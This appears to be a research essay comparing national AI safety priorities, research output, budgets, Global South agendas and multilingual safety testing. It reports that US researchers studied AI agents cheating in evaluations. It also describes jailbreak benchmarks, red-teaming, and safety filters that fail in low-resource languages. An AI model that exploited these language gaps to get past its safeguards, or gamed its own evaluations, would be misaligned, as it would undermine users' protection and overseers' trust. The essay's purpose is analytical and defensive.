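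The American case is different because the government changed the centre's mandate as well as its name. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the renamed centre to develop security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards. NIST says the centre takes part in the international network of institutes to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The focus on competition with China and on promoting American products is a substantive shift towards industrial policy.

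But the centre still tests advanced models. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow tests before and after release. The centre has also published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. Any safety programme would study this problem, and it matters just as much to a government that only wants reliable products.

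NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its AI consortium in May 2026. The consortium kept some of its earlier work and added adoption and innovation to its aims. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST hadn't publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Outsiders can therefore compare how the consortium was described before and after the change, but not the research it did.

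The centre's latest name is a useful control case because the label changed without changing the defined subject, at least for now. In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* points out that the order defines the new term as the same technologies the old one covered.

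Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so translators have to choose between them. The English titles of Chinese documents include both an "AI *Safety* Governance Framework" and guidelines on the "*Security* of Generative AI Services". A count of how often each country's documents mention "safety" would therefore partly depend on translators' word choices.

### How many safety articles does each country publish?

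Most safety research happens outside national institutes, so counts of published articles cover more of it. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts English-language articles on AI safety with at least one author from an organisation in each country. An article with authors in two countries counts for both. In ETO's *AI safety*, the United States has 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total. China has 6,772 (12%), Germany 2,588 (5%), the UK 2,471 (4%) and India 2,327 (4%). Canada follows with 1,486 (3%) and Japan with 931 (2%).

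These figures depend heavily on what counts as safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses "a very broad definition" covering safety, security and related concerns. A machine-learning model picks out the articles and sometimes includes the wrong ones. Because ETO puts safety at only about 2% of all AI research, even a small rate of false positives among the other 98% could noticeably inflate the total. The count also treats safety as a single topic, so it can't show whether Chinese authors write more about attacks on image recognition and American authors more about deceptive chatbots.

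The six-year totals don't show how quickly other countries are catching up with the United States. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, Chinese output by 365% and Indian output by 1,481%. If each country grew at a steady rate, the United States would have published about 2,500 articles in 2024, China 2,100, India 1,000 and the UK 600. India would be third that year, although it ranks fifth over the whole period. These estimates are rough because growth was probably uneven.

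The United States has authors on 30% of the most-cited safety articles, compared with 16% for China. American articles average 48 citations and Indian ones 13. Part of this gap must come from age, since much of India's output is too recent to have been cited often. Tsinghua University in China has 145 highly cited safety articles, more than any other organisation, and Carnegie Mellon has 126.

ETO's two editions can't show a trend in America's share of AI safety research, because ETO's underlying data or its method of classification must have changed between them. The earlier edition, covering 2018 to 2023, put the share at 30%, and the later one put it at 21%. The later edition replaces 2018 with 2024, and American output was growing, so it should contain more American articles than the earlier one. It contains 11,829, whereas 30% of the roughly 45,000 articles in the earlier edition is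 about 13,500.

China seems to publish less on safety than its share of AI research overall would suggest. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts its share of all AI publications at nearly 36% by 2025. That is three times its share of safety articles, but the two figures come from different databases and periods. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* allows a fairer comparison, since it applies the same English-language limit to research on autonomy, such as self-driving vehicles. China has 19% of autonomy articles and the United States 18%, whereas China is well behind the United States in safety.

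A difference in national interest would explain this and fit with ETO's *The state of global AI research*, which finds that Chinese researchers focus more on robotics and computer vision. Language could also explain some of it. Chinese engineers may publish work on self-driving cars in English for an international audience, but publish work on the 31 risk categories in Chinese, because only Chinese companies have to meet that standard. ETO would then miss the research in which China differs most from other countries.

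### What a budget reveals about priorities

Budgets are a poor measure of how much priority a country gives AI safety. Britain's AI safety institute has about eight times the budget of the American centre and serves a population one-fifth the size, so it spends about 40 times as much per person. Yet the two countries published almost the same number of safety articles per person between 2019 and 2024, about 35 per million people.

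The budget comparison leaves out nearly everyone else who does this research. The American centre works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, and its $10 million doesn't include what they spend. The United States also has most of the leading AI companies, which employ their own safety researchers. Britain may spend more on a central institute partly because it has fewer such companies.

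Agencies within a country divide up the work as well. ARIA is a British public research funder separate from the AI Security Institute. Its *Funded projects* lists British teams working on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as intended. Someone who read only the Institute's agenda would underestimate British interest in this field.

Countries may divide up the work too. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that Britain will share its institute's expertise with other countries. A smaller country that relied on British tests for biological misuse might fund no research on biological weapons, even if its ministers thought them the gravest risk.

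New funding can show a government's priorities better than an existing budget, because officials have to decide where to put it. In October 2026, the British government announced an extra £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats, which defends against disease and weapons in general. Its funding suggests that ministers take these threats very seriously, but whether it counts as AI safety research depends on the definition. Including it would nearly double the amount of new money.

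The announcement followed months of security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. It also came two days after organisations around the world had shut down websites because AI had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The government may have learned something about the size of the risk, or it may have needed to be seen to act. The first explanation becomes more plausible if the extra spending on cyber security continues after the news coverage ends.

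## What do researchers in Africa, Asia and Latin America put first?

Most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America have no national AI safety institute, so few budgets or test results show what they put first. The agendas their researchers have written are more informative. Most start with harms that are already happening, such as disinformation, surveillance, unreliable tools and lost jobs, and explain why local conditions make them worse. But few of the researchers dismiss the risks of more advanced AI. Cecil Abungu, for example, helped write both the main African agenda and the most detailed argument that poorer countries should worry about future systems.

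### An African list of harms

Samuel Segun, Rachel Adams and 23 co-authors, most of them at African institutions, published *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* in August 2025. They sort harms into the same three groups as the International AI Safety Report (malicious use, malfunction and wider effects on society), but explain why each harm may be worse in Africa.

| Harm | Why it may be worse in African countries |
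|---|---|
| Government surveillance | Many leaders have a record of not tolerating opposition |
| Disinformation | People rely heavily on social media, and rural areas often have no official presence to correct false claims |
| Fraud | Mobile money is popular, and governments struggle to enforce data protection laws |
| AI in armed conflict | Armed groups already attack army bases, where they could seize AI-enabled weapons |
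| Unreliable or biased tools | Developers train models mostly on American and European data, and power cuts can stop a diagnostic tool from working |
| Job losses | Countries such as Kenya and Ghana have built industries on outsourced office work, which AI can automate |
| Environmental damage | Data centres need water, which some countries lack, and discarded electronics end up in African dumps |
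| Foreign control | American and Chinese companies supply much of the technology |

Most of these explanations concern vulnerability. Segun and colleagues accept that AI may be less widespread in Africa than elsewhere, which means less exposure to some of its failures. Greater vulnerability could outweigh the lower exposure, but they don't measure either.

Some of the evidence Segun and colleagues give predates current AI technology. They describe how false rumours led people to refuse treatment or attack health workers during Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 2018 and 2020. This shows how much damage disinformation can do, but spreading those rumours didn't require AI. They also report that AI-altered audio clips worsened ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election, and cite a BBC article about false claims over academic qualifications. Iluobe and Selvan take the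 same Kenyan example from Segun and colleagues, so it counts as one report. The evidence from Ghana is firmer, because OpenAI said in 2025 that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write comments and articles about the country's presidential election, though this doesn't show that the comments changed anyone's vote.

Segun and colleagues worry about foreign control through AI, much as the American government does when it searches Chinese models for backdoors, but their concern covers both American and Chinese suppliers. They cite a 2020 report that accused China of spying on the African Union's headquarters through the building's security cameras, which China denies. A government that buys all its AI from abroad may want research on how to check any supplier's system.

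The list leaves out biological weapons. It has a heading on "loss of control", but the text below it covers drones, mercenaries and terrorists who might hijack military AI, not AI that escapes human control. But Segun and colleagues include existential risks in their definition of AI safety, and they want an African institute to have enough computing power to test the most advanced models. The continent hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, so such tests are very hard to run there now.

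Their plan has five parts: policy based on human rights, the new institute, public education, an early warning system and an annual African Union forum. The early warning system is the most specific research proposal. It would use language models to look for inflammatory messages in languages that platforms rarely monitor, such as Oromo, and image-recognition software to look for deepfakes. It would cover social media, messaging and radio, and alert journalists, community groups and the authorities. Researchers would also build tests in at least 25 African languages to measure how accurate and fair the system is.

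An early warning system like this could also help governments suppress dissent. Segun and colleagues describe how Nigeria's government asked Twitter for access that would let it delete posts it considered anti-government. They don't say who would run the early warning system or whether it could read private messages, but their emphasis on human rights suggests they would want strict limits. Detecting incitement without giving a government a list of its critics is a separate research problem, and it is more urgent where courts can't stop the government from misusing the list.

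### Safety research as part of development

Wiaterek and Perlo (2025), in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, argue that governments do not have to choose between safety and growth, and that safety work helps development in three ways. Laws and trained staff make it easier to build an AI industry, people are more willing to use AI they trust, and a country with its own safety priorities depends less on foreign ones. They also fear that AI could worsen several existing crises at once and undo progress on the United Nations' development goals, which governments short of money would find especially hard to manage.

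The argument about trust is the weakest of the three. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did. If people already trust AI, better safeguards may do little to increase its use. The safeguards would still be valuable, because people who trust a bad system are easier to harm, but that is a reason to expect them to reduce harm rather than speed up growth.

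Wiaterek and Perlo think that researchers in Africa, Asia and Latin America shouldn't replicate existing safety work. They suggest measuring how AI affects the informal economy (work without formal contracts or protections), building culturally appropriate tests of what models can do, and testing safety in local languages. This is advice about how to divide up the work, so we can infer little from it about which risks they consider most serious. They also want regional bodies to speak for their members on potentially catastrophic risks.

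### Agendas from other regions

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has run a series of articles on AI safety from researchers in five regions. In the introduction, *A new writing series*, Okolo (2025) complains that AI safety often favours abstract future scenarios over harms that marginalised people face now. Her summaries of the regions and the planned articles show that concerns differ by region.

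| Region | Main concerns | Proposed work |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Dependence on the companies that release open models; little technical safety research | Study how open models affect local safety work |
| South-East Asia | Little influence on international discussions; smaller countries such as Laos left out altogether | Tests in local languages, regional infrastructure, training, public involvement |
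| Latin America | National policies that still need practical measures behind them | Technical safety measures, tests in several languages and cultures, rules suited to local conditions |
| Caribbean | Safety policies that overlook small islands; a role as a passive provider of data | Coordinated policy, accountability, more control over data |
| Pacific islands | Climate and economic damage; growth put before sustainability | Indigenous approaches based on environmental justice and control of digital technology |

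A funder who read only the African agenda would expect the call for tests in local languages, but could underestimate how much the Pacific contributor cares about AI's harm to the environment. The regions also differ widely in how far they have developed AI governance. Okolo counts 25 AI governance initiatives in Singapore alone, while no country in the non-Latin Caribbean had published a national AI strategy when she wrote. A Caribbean government may first need people who can assess an AI system, whereas Singapore can fund specialised research.

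The series is not a neutral sample of opinion. One stated aim of Brookings' *AI Safety and the Global Majority* is to "counter Western-centric assumptions in AI safety". A Peruvian researcher who thought the Singapore Consensus suited Peru well, for example, would probably have been less likely to be invited.

Okolo also recommends testing AI on exams from these regions, such as Brazil's national high school exam, the West African school certificate and Thailand's medical licensing exam. This would be fairer than relying on the American bar exam. But these exams mostly measure what a model knows, so a model could pass the Thai medical exam and still help a user make a poison.

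### A research network and twelve questions

Organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026. The founding partners include Digital Futures Lab and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, both in India, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, and ITS Rio in Brazil. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) describes five projects planned for the first year:

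- tests of how well AI works in many languages
- a classification of harms related to gender, as a basis for recording incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI
- better evaluation methods, including ways to study effects on jobs
- an assessment of whether AI health tools meet the needs of doctors

None of these is about weapons, hacking or loss of control. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, argued that local organisations can see risks that laboratory tests miss because they are close to where people use AI. Another speaker, Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub, gave the example of a farming assistant with a male voice. She suggested that a woman who uses it where gender inequality is high might face a greater risk of violence at home, though she didn't report a case. A standard safety test would miss this problem because the assistant's answers could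 all be correct.

The project on government purchasing is a sensible choice for countries that don't build their own models. A health ministry can't redesign a foreign company's chatbot, but it can refuse to buy one that fails a test. That only works if a suitable test exists, and Abhishek Singh of the Indian government's AI programme said that India lacks tests for many of its 22 official languages.

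The twelve questions in AI4GS's *AI for the Global South* came from a meeting at Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI in Abu Dhabi in December 2025. More than 40 researchers, policymakers and others discussed problems in their own fields, refined them in mixed groups and voted on a final set. The questions mostly concern development: education, institutions, research networks, cheaper AI, control over data, languages, food and energy, jobs and cultural identity. Safety is mentioned by name only as a part of some questions, such as whether "helpful, honest, harmless", a common standard for chatbots, means the same thing in every community.

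A broader definition of safety research would include much more of the list. One question is how to measure AI's effects quickly enough to be useful. Randomised trials can take so long that the company has changed the model before the results arrive, so organisations often fall back on user numbers or test scores, which don't show whether anyone is better off. AI4GS proposes faster surveys, and audits that researchers can carry out with only part of a company's data. If safety means preventing harm, this work clearly counts, because a faster method could reveal within three months that an AI tutor is making children worse at reading. Someone who thinks of safety as preventing disasters might call it development economics.

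Another question is how to protect informal workers, who make up over two-thirds of the labour force in the Global South and more than 80% in its poorest countries. AI4GS warns that AI might displace workers very differently in Indonesia than in Uganda, or in South Africa than in Bolivia. A study from one of these countries might therefore be a poor guide to the others, and American employment data may be too.

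These agendas are less independent of each other than they may seem. Joanna Wiaterek co-wrote the African agenda, the paper with Perlo and a Brookings article on Africa, the last with Abungu and Okolo. Segun's employer helped found the new network. Microsoft sponsored the Abu Dhabi meeting and has promised to support the network with infrastructure and data. There is no sign that Microsoft chose the topics, and research on cheap, locally owned AI does not look designed to benefit it. But a company can influence an agenda simply by choosing which meetings to fund.

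### What African governments write about

Iluobe and Selvan's study can help check whether governments share the researchers' concerns. It covers national strategies, as well as speeches and statements from ten countries and the African Union dating from 2023 to 2026. Iluobe and Selvan read every document in full because there were too few, and they varied too much, to classify with software. They rated each national strategy on its tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and level of detail in its plans. They also sorted each government's speeches into one of three types. "Development Champion" speeches focus on growth and contain little about risk, "Governance Advocate" speeches give more weight to ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancer" speeches combine the two.

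| Country or body | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches | Type of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance Advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Ghana, Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
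| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development Champion |
| Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Uganda | Not rated | Low | Development Champion |
| Senegal, Egypt, Benin, Mauritania | Low | Not rated | Not rated |

Iluobe and Selvan write that South Africa, Kenya and Morocco put more emphasis on governance, while Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal focus more on adoption and growth. This contrast fits the speeches better than the strategies, since Ethiopia's strategy got the same safety rating as Kenya's and a higher one than South Africa's.

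When African governments discuss AI safety, they mostly write about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan call these "proximate" risks. They found little on "structural" risks, which include the concentration of power, the erosion of democracy, dependence on foreign technology and the dangers of more capable AI. They didn't publish how often each topic appeared, so their study can't show whether these governments care more about disinformation or jobs.

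The two groups also overlap. Kenya's strategy discusses data colonialism and the power of large platforms, which are closely related to dependence on foreign technology. According to Segun and colleagues, the African Union asks governments in its strategy to develop rules for the safety of "advanced and complex AI systems". African governments have written about these problems, but less than about privacy.

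### What silence about a risk means

A government may leave a risk out of its strategy because it has considered the risk and decided that other things come first. Some evidence supports this explanation. Iluobe and Selvan gave their highest rating for detail to five of the six strategies with a low safety rating, so these governments could write thorough plans and still gave safety little space. Ethiopian officials had covered safety in their strategy, so they presumably knew about it when they gave speeches that barely mentioned it.

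But a government that can write a detailed plan for digital skills may have nobody who can judge whether an AI system might evade human control. African governments tend to cover topics for which they already have laws. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. A ministry can refer a privacy problem to an existing office but may have no office to handle a problem with autonomous AI agents. Iluobe and Selvan add that disinformation and privacy violations have identifiable victims, sometimes including politicians.

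Lack of information is harder to detect, but the ratings offer some evidence of it. In six of the thirteen countries, the government works mainly in French or Arabic: Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Benin, Mauritania, Egypt and Morocco. Five of these six countries' strategies got a low safety rating, compared with only one of the other seven, Zambia's. Much of the debate about AI safety takes place in English, so officials who work in other languages may come across less of it. The pattern could also be a coincidence, or a problem with the ratings, since Iluobe and Selvan left out some speeches because of language and translation difficulties. An easy way to check would be to have French- and Arabic-speaking researchers rate the same strategies again.

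Officials may also leave a risk out of a national plan because they think they can do little about it. Zambia can't do much on its own to stop an American company from building a dangerous model, so its officials might reasonably omit the subject, however serious they think it is.

Interviews with the people who drafted the strategies could distinguish between these explanations. Officials who had discussed a risk and had staff to work on it, but chose to leave it out, probably gave it low priority. If they wanted to include it but had no one to write the section, they lacked capacity. If they had never heard of it, they lacked information. A research funder should treat only the first case as a local preference.

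### The case for caring about highly capable AI

Abungu and colleagues argue that countries in the Global South have strong reasons of their own to care about advanced AI. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and in December 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years. They describe six dangers.

The first concern is economic. Many poorer countries have grown by exporting goods and services that rely on cheap labour. If AI can do call-centre work for less, companies will move that work back to richer countries, and capable robots could later have the same effect on manufacturing. Richer countries would also get most of the productivity gains, because they have the infrastructure and the skilled workers.

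AI weapons could make armed conflict more deadly in Africa, which had about 31 conflicts involving states in 2020. Abungu and colleagues point out that foreign governments already supply drones to factions in wars such as Sudan's, so armed groups in poor countries may get advanced AI weapons even if they can't afford them. Smuggling and falling prices would also make such weapons easier to get.

Advanced AI could help authoritarian governments stay in power. An autocrat now depends on police and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI systems would be less likely to disobey on moral grounds. Courts and civil society groups are the usual safeguards, but in many of these countries they are weak, short of money or corrupt.

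AI may more easily manipulate people who trust it and have had little schooling. Western values may also displace local ones, because developers train models mostly on Western text and then adjust them using the judgements of people with their own cultural biases. Abungu and colleagues doubt that retraining a model on local data would fully solve this.

The last danger is that AI with goals of its own could cause mass deaths or human extinction. Abungu and colleagues base their argument less on local vulnerability here, because everyone would be at risk. They argue it would be especially unjust for people to die from a technology that mostly benefited other countries, and that extinction would violate the duty to future generations found in many local traditions.

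Five of these six dangers are larger versions of harms that also appear in the African agenda, which makes the choice between present harms and future risks less stark. For example, a study of how armed groups in the Sahel get drones would be useful now and more useful if the drones become autonomous. The sixth danger is much the same as the one the Singapore Consensus warns about.

Abungu and colleagues also argue that these countries should try to influence advanced AI while companies are still developing it, rather than wait and regulate it when it arrives. People could get around a national ban with a virtual private network, the data centres that run the models may be abroad, and regulators have little money and few AI specialists. They recommend expert groups that focus on highly capable AI, national policies that address it, and coalitions to pressure AI companies and Western governments.

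The weakest point is whether such pressure would work. Abungu and colleagues themselves say these countries have limited bargaining power. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues more hopefully that India, Singapore and some coalitions could have real influence over efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe, partly because of how companies build and use advanced models and partly because such countries have helped shape international rules before.

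AI4GS suggests that some of that influence might come from AI developers' reliance on the Global South for inexpensive data work, text and speech in many languages, and large numbers of users. A coalition of governments could threaten to restrict access to these. The threat would be more credible from India than from Benin, and it would be less effective if AI took over the data work, which is a reason to make it soon.

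Even if all of this is right, these countries could still use methods developed elsewhere for keeping AI under control. But foreign researchers are less likely to study how advanced AI would affect, say, Kenya's outsourcing industry, its elections or the wars in neighbouring countries. The expert groups could take on questions like these.

### Is there a "Global South" to have priorities?

These researchers don't agree on which countries they mean. Abungu and colleagues count more than 130 countries and exclude China and Singapore, while *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* uses Singapore as one of its two main examples. AI4GS defines the Global South as the places, languages and cultures that AI research has under-represented. It met in the United Arab Emirates, a rich country with its own advanced AI models.

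Radiya-Dixit and Christin found that many people who use the term "Global South" dislike it. Their interviewees said the term can imply that a country is behind in technology, that its people don't understand technology, and that it is mainly a market for American products. A South African researcher said China and South Africa both use the label, but "their Global South and our Global South [are] not the same". An Ethiopian researcher in Europe uses it anyway, because it makes Western readers more likely to notice his work. Some of the apparent agreement across the Global South may therefore come from how researchers have to present their work to get attention and funding.

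Differences within the Global South can be as large as those between it and the Global North. Morocco's strategy and speeches both got a high rating for safety, while Côte d'Ivoire's both got a low one. In the UN survey, Africa and Asia-Pacific were further apart on human rights violations than the West was from all the other regions combined. A rich country can also have more in common with a poor one than the label suggests. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said at the network's launch that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies", which would put both Portugal and Peru outside it.

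The label can still help countries that each have little influence bargain together, and Radiya-Dixit and Christin accept that it can help marginalised groups win funding and attention. But countries can bargain together without having the same research needs. Kenya and Fiji could jointly demand access to advanced models, then use it to study election disinformation in one country and the cost of data centres in the other.

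Replacing "Global South" with "Majority World" or "Global Majority" wouldn't help much, because these terms cover just as many different places. Radiya-Dixit and Christin advise researchers to name the region, country or community they mean. For example, the claim that the Global South needs research on AI and jobs is almost impossible to test, but a funder can check whether Kenya needs to know how many of its call-centre workers AI will replace, and a researcher can start work on that question.

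## Do safety results carry over between languages?

Researchers in Africa and Asia want safety tests in local languages, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for them too. How much of this work a country needs to do itself depends on how well safeguards built for English work in other languages. In 2023 they often failed. By 2026 the strongest commercial models did about as well on translated tests as on English ones, but many open-weight models and safety filters didn't. Models can also miss harms that only someone with local knowledge would notice.

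### Why safeguards weaken outside English

A language model learns most of its languages in the first stage of training, from huge amounts of text. Safety training comes later, when developers use examples and human ratings to teach it which requests to refuse. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) points out that most of this later material is in English. A model can therefore be fairly fluent in a language in which it has had almost no safety training.

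Translating safety training data into another language doesn't always make a model safer. For *The Language Barrier* (2024), researchers trained a model on the same safety data in different languages. Training in high-resource languages reduced harmful answers, but training in low-resource ones made little or no difference, perhaps because the model understood them too poorly to learn much. *MPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern in three open-weight models, whose preference for safe answers over unsafe ones was weaker in lower-resource languages.

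Poor understanding of a language can also make a model look safer than it is. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten African languages and found that the models often failed to help with dangerous requests only because their answers were so badly written. A model that improves at Wolof could therefore become less safe for a while, because it might start giving useful answers to dangerous requests before it learns to refuse them.

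Many companies also use a filter, a separate model that checks messages for harmful content. Researchers often score filters by F1, which combines the share of harmful messages the filter catches with the share of flagged messages that are actually harmful. Mustafa and Wu cite a Singaporean test in which one filter, WildGuard, scored 79% on Singlish (a local creole based on English) and 2% on Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 67% on Singlish and 0.06% on Chinese, so a filter can offer almost no protection even in a language with over a billion speakers. WildGuard's developers built it for English, which explains its low Tamil score, but a company in Singapore that installed it would still leave Tamil speakers with little protection.

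Some harms also disappear in translation. Calling someone of Asian descent a "banana" can be an insult, meaning that they are "yellow on the outside and white on the inside". In a language without this slang, a literal translation refers only to the fruit, so a test that uses it no longer tests how a model handles the insult.

### How the gap has changed since 2023

*All Languages Matter* (2023) reports that four widely used models were less safe in other languages than in English. Another early test, MultiJail, used 315 English prompts translated into nine languages. According to Mustafa and Wu, models gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

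*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated MultiJail on 13 models from 2025 and 2026, collecting 81,900 answers in ten languages. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gaps between languages were within 1%. This is good evidence that developers can fix the original problem, but perhaps not that they have fixed it for every kind of request, because the MultiJail prompts have been public for years and developers may have trained on them or on similar ones.

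*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) has results for 14 models on 670 prompts in English and the same number in each of three other languages. The language model GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers. The published scores compare English with all four languages together, which makes the gap look smaller because English is a quarter of the total. The last column below leaves out the English answers.

| Model | English | All four languages | Other three languages (estimated) |
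|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

(A score of 1 is the safest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the estimate is (4 × 0.53 − 0.65) ÷ 3 = 0.49.)

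In these results, scores vary far more between models than between languages. The largest language gap is 0.16, while the best and worst models are 0.80 apart in English alone. A health ministry worried about unsafe answers in its own language would gain more by replacing Mistral Large with GPT-5.5 than by closing Mistral Large's language gap. But a ministry that needs an open-weight model to keep patient data in the country can't make that switch.

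Open-weight models account for much of the remaining gap in speech as well. *RedVox* (2026) tested models that respond to spoken requests and found that 5.1% of answers in English were unsafe, compared with 10.0% in other languages. The commercial models all had overall unsafe rates of 3.1% or lower, but Voxtral, an open-weight model, reached 28% in Spanish and French, about 15 percentage points above its rate in English. Spanish and French are not low-resource languages, so a shortage of text can't be the whole explanation.

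*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small test of Llama-3.1-8B, an older open-weight model. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English, but 35 to the same prompts in five other languages (9.3% of 375 answers). The rates ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. Another small model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, labelled the answers, and no native speakers checked them. With only 75 English prompts, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

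Some models are safer in other languages than in English. In their main study, Lee and colleagues wrote or adapted 1,235 prompts about weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. Expert translators put them into Korean, and panels of language models judged the answers against a checklist for each prompt. The models generally gave less harmful detail in Korean. When Lee and colleagues removed the wording meant to get around safeguards, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models were safer in English.

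Extra caution has a downside if models also refuse harmless requests. Mustafa and Wu report that in one test, Claude gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but was oversensitive more often. Only five of the 27 safety tests they reviewed systematically measured this kind of error. If a nurse in Bangkok can't get an answer about a drug's maximum dose, that is a safety problem, but it wouldn't show up in a count of harmful answers.

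Counting refusals can hide other failures too. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that multilingual tests check only whether a model refuses or complies, so they miss conversations in which it goes along with a user's dangerous assumption. For example, a model might refuse every request in Hausa for help making a weapon, yet agree with a patient who believes a herbal drink can replace insulin.

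### When the harm depends on local knowledge

Azime and colleagues combined local situations with local languages. They used an AI model, Grok 3, to write scenarios about particular African countries, along with safe and unsafe prompts for each. Native speakers checked the scenarios and labelled the prompts, and reviewers corrected machine translations into the ten languages. Samuel Segun, one of the co-authors, had called for such tests in his African agenda.

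Nearly half of the filters scored 53% or lower at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in these languages. About half the prompts were unsafe, so guessing at random would score about 50%. Larger filters weren't necessarily better, since the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma beat the 27-billion-parameter version. Companies may be better off checking messages with general-purpose language models, which did better than the specialised filters.

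South Asian languages show a similar range of failures. In *IndicSafe* (2026), ten models each answered 6,000 culturally grounded prompts across 12 languages. Of the 60,000 answers, 18.7% were unsafe and 18.4% were refusals. The unsafe share was 49.5% for Qwen and 20.7% for GPT-4o. These totals contain no English answers, so they can't separate the effect of language from the effect of unfamiliar subjects.

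Lee and colleagues separated the effect of language from that of cultural setting for 670 of their prompts, writing each in English and Korean with either American or Korean people, places and institutions. In some models, the Korean details partly cancelled out the extra caution that the Korean language produced. Translating only the words would have made these models look safer than they were.

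Replacing an American agency with a Korean one in a test prompt leaves the original idea of harm intact. Lee and colleagues note that two other Korean tests found more failures when prompts reflected Korean culture, and suggest this is partly because one of them included new questions on sensitive Korean history and social topics. Local researchers seem most useful for finding such questions, because translators can adapt only questions that already exist.

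Local categories of harm also need scrutiny. Mustafa and Wu describe an Indonesian test with seven categories missing from standard lists, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the national philosophy. A safety filter should stop a model from stirring up violence between regions, but one that also blocks discussion of independence movements may protect the government rather than the public, as China's content rules can. An outside developer who adopts the local list without checking who wrote it could build censorship into the filter.

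### What Singapore's challenge measured

In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming challenge to find cultural stereotypes in four models: Claude 3.5, Llama, Aya and SEA-LION, which a Singaporean organisation built for South-East Asian languages. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in language, culture and society from nine Asian countries took part in person, and another 308 people from seven countries took part online.

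Participants posed as ordinary users rather than attackers. One asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, and the model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. The exchange was in English, but a judge who didn't recognise the names would have missed the ethnic stereotypes.

At the in-person event, participants flagged 829 English answers as biased, and human annotators agreed with 408 of those flags (49.2%). In regional languages, participants flagged 1,380 answers, and annotators agreed with 927 (67.2%). IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker in regional languages.

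The percentages don't measure how often the models failed, because they leave out the answers that nobody flagged. If a participant tried 100 prompts, flagged ten answers and had seven accepted, the acceptance rate would be 70% but the failure rate might be only 7%. IMDA staff scored the English answers, while an annotator from each country scored the regional ones, so the gap could partly reflect stricter marking in English. Participants may also have been more fluent in their own languages, and they could reuse prompts from the English round.

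The list of concerns is probably more useful than the percentages. Before the event, experts from each country named the biases that worried them most. Those from India added caste, and those from South Korea added physical appearance. A developer could then test for both in any language, but someone in India or South Korea had to raise them first.

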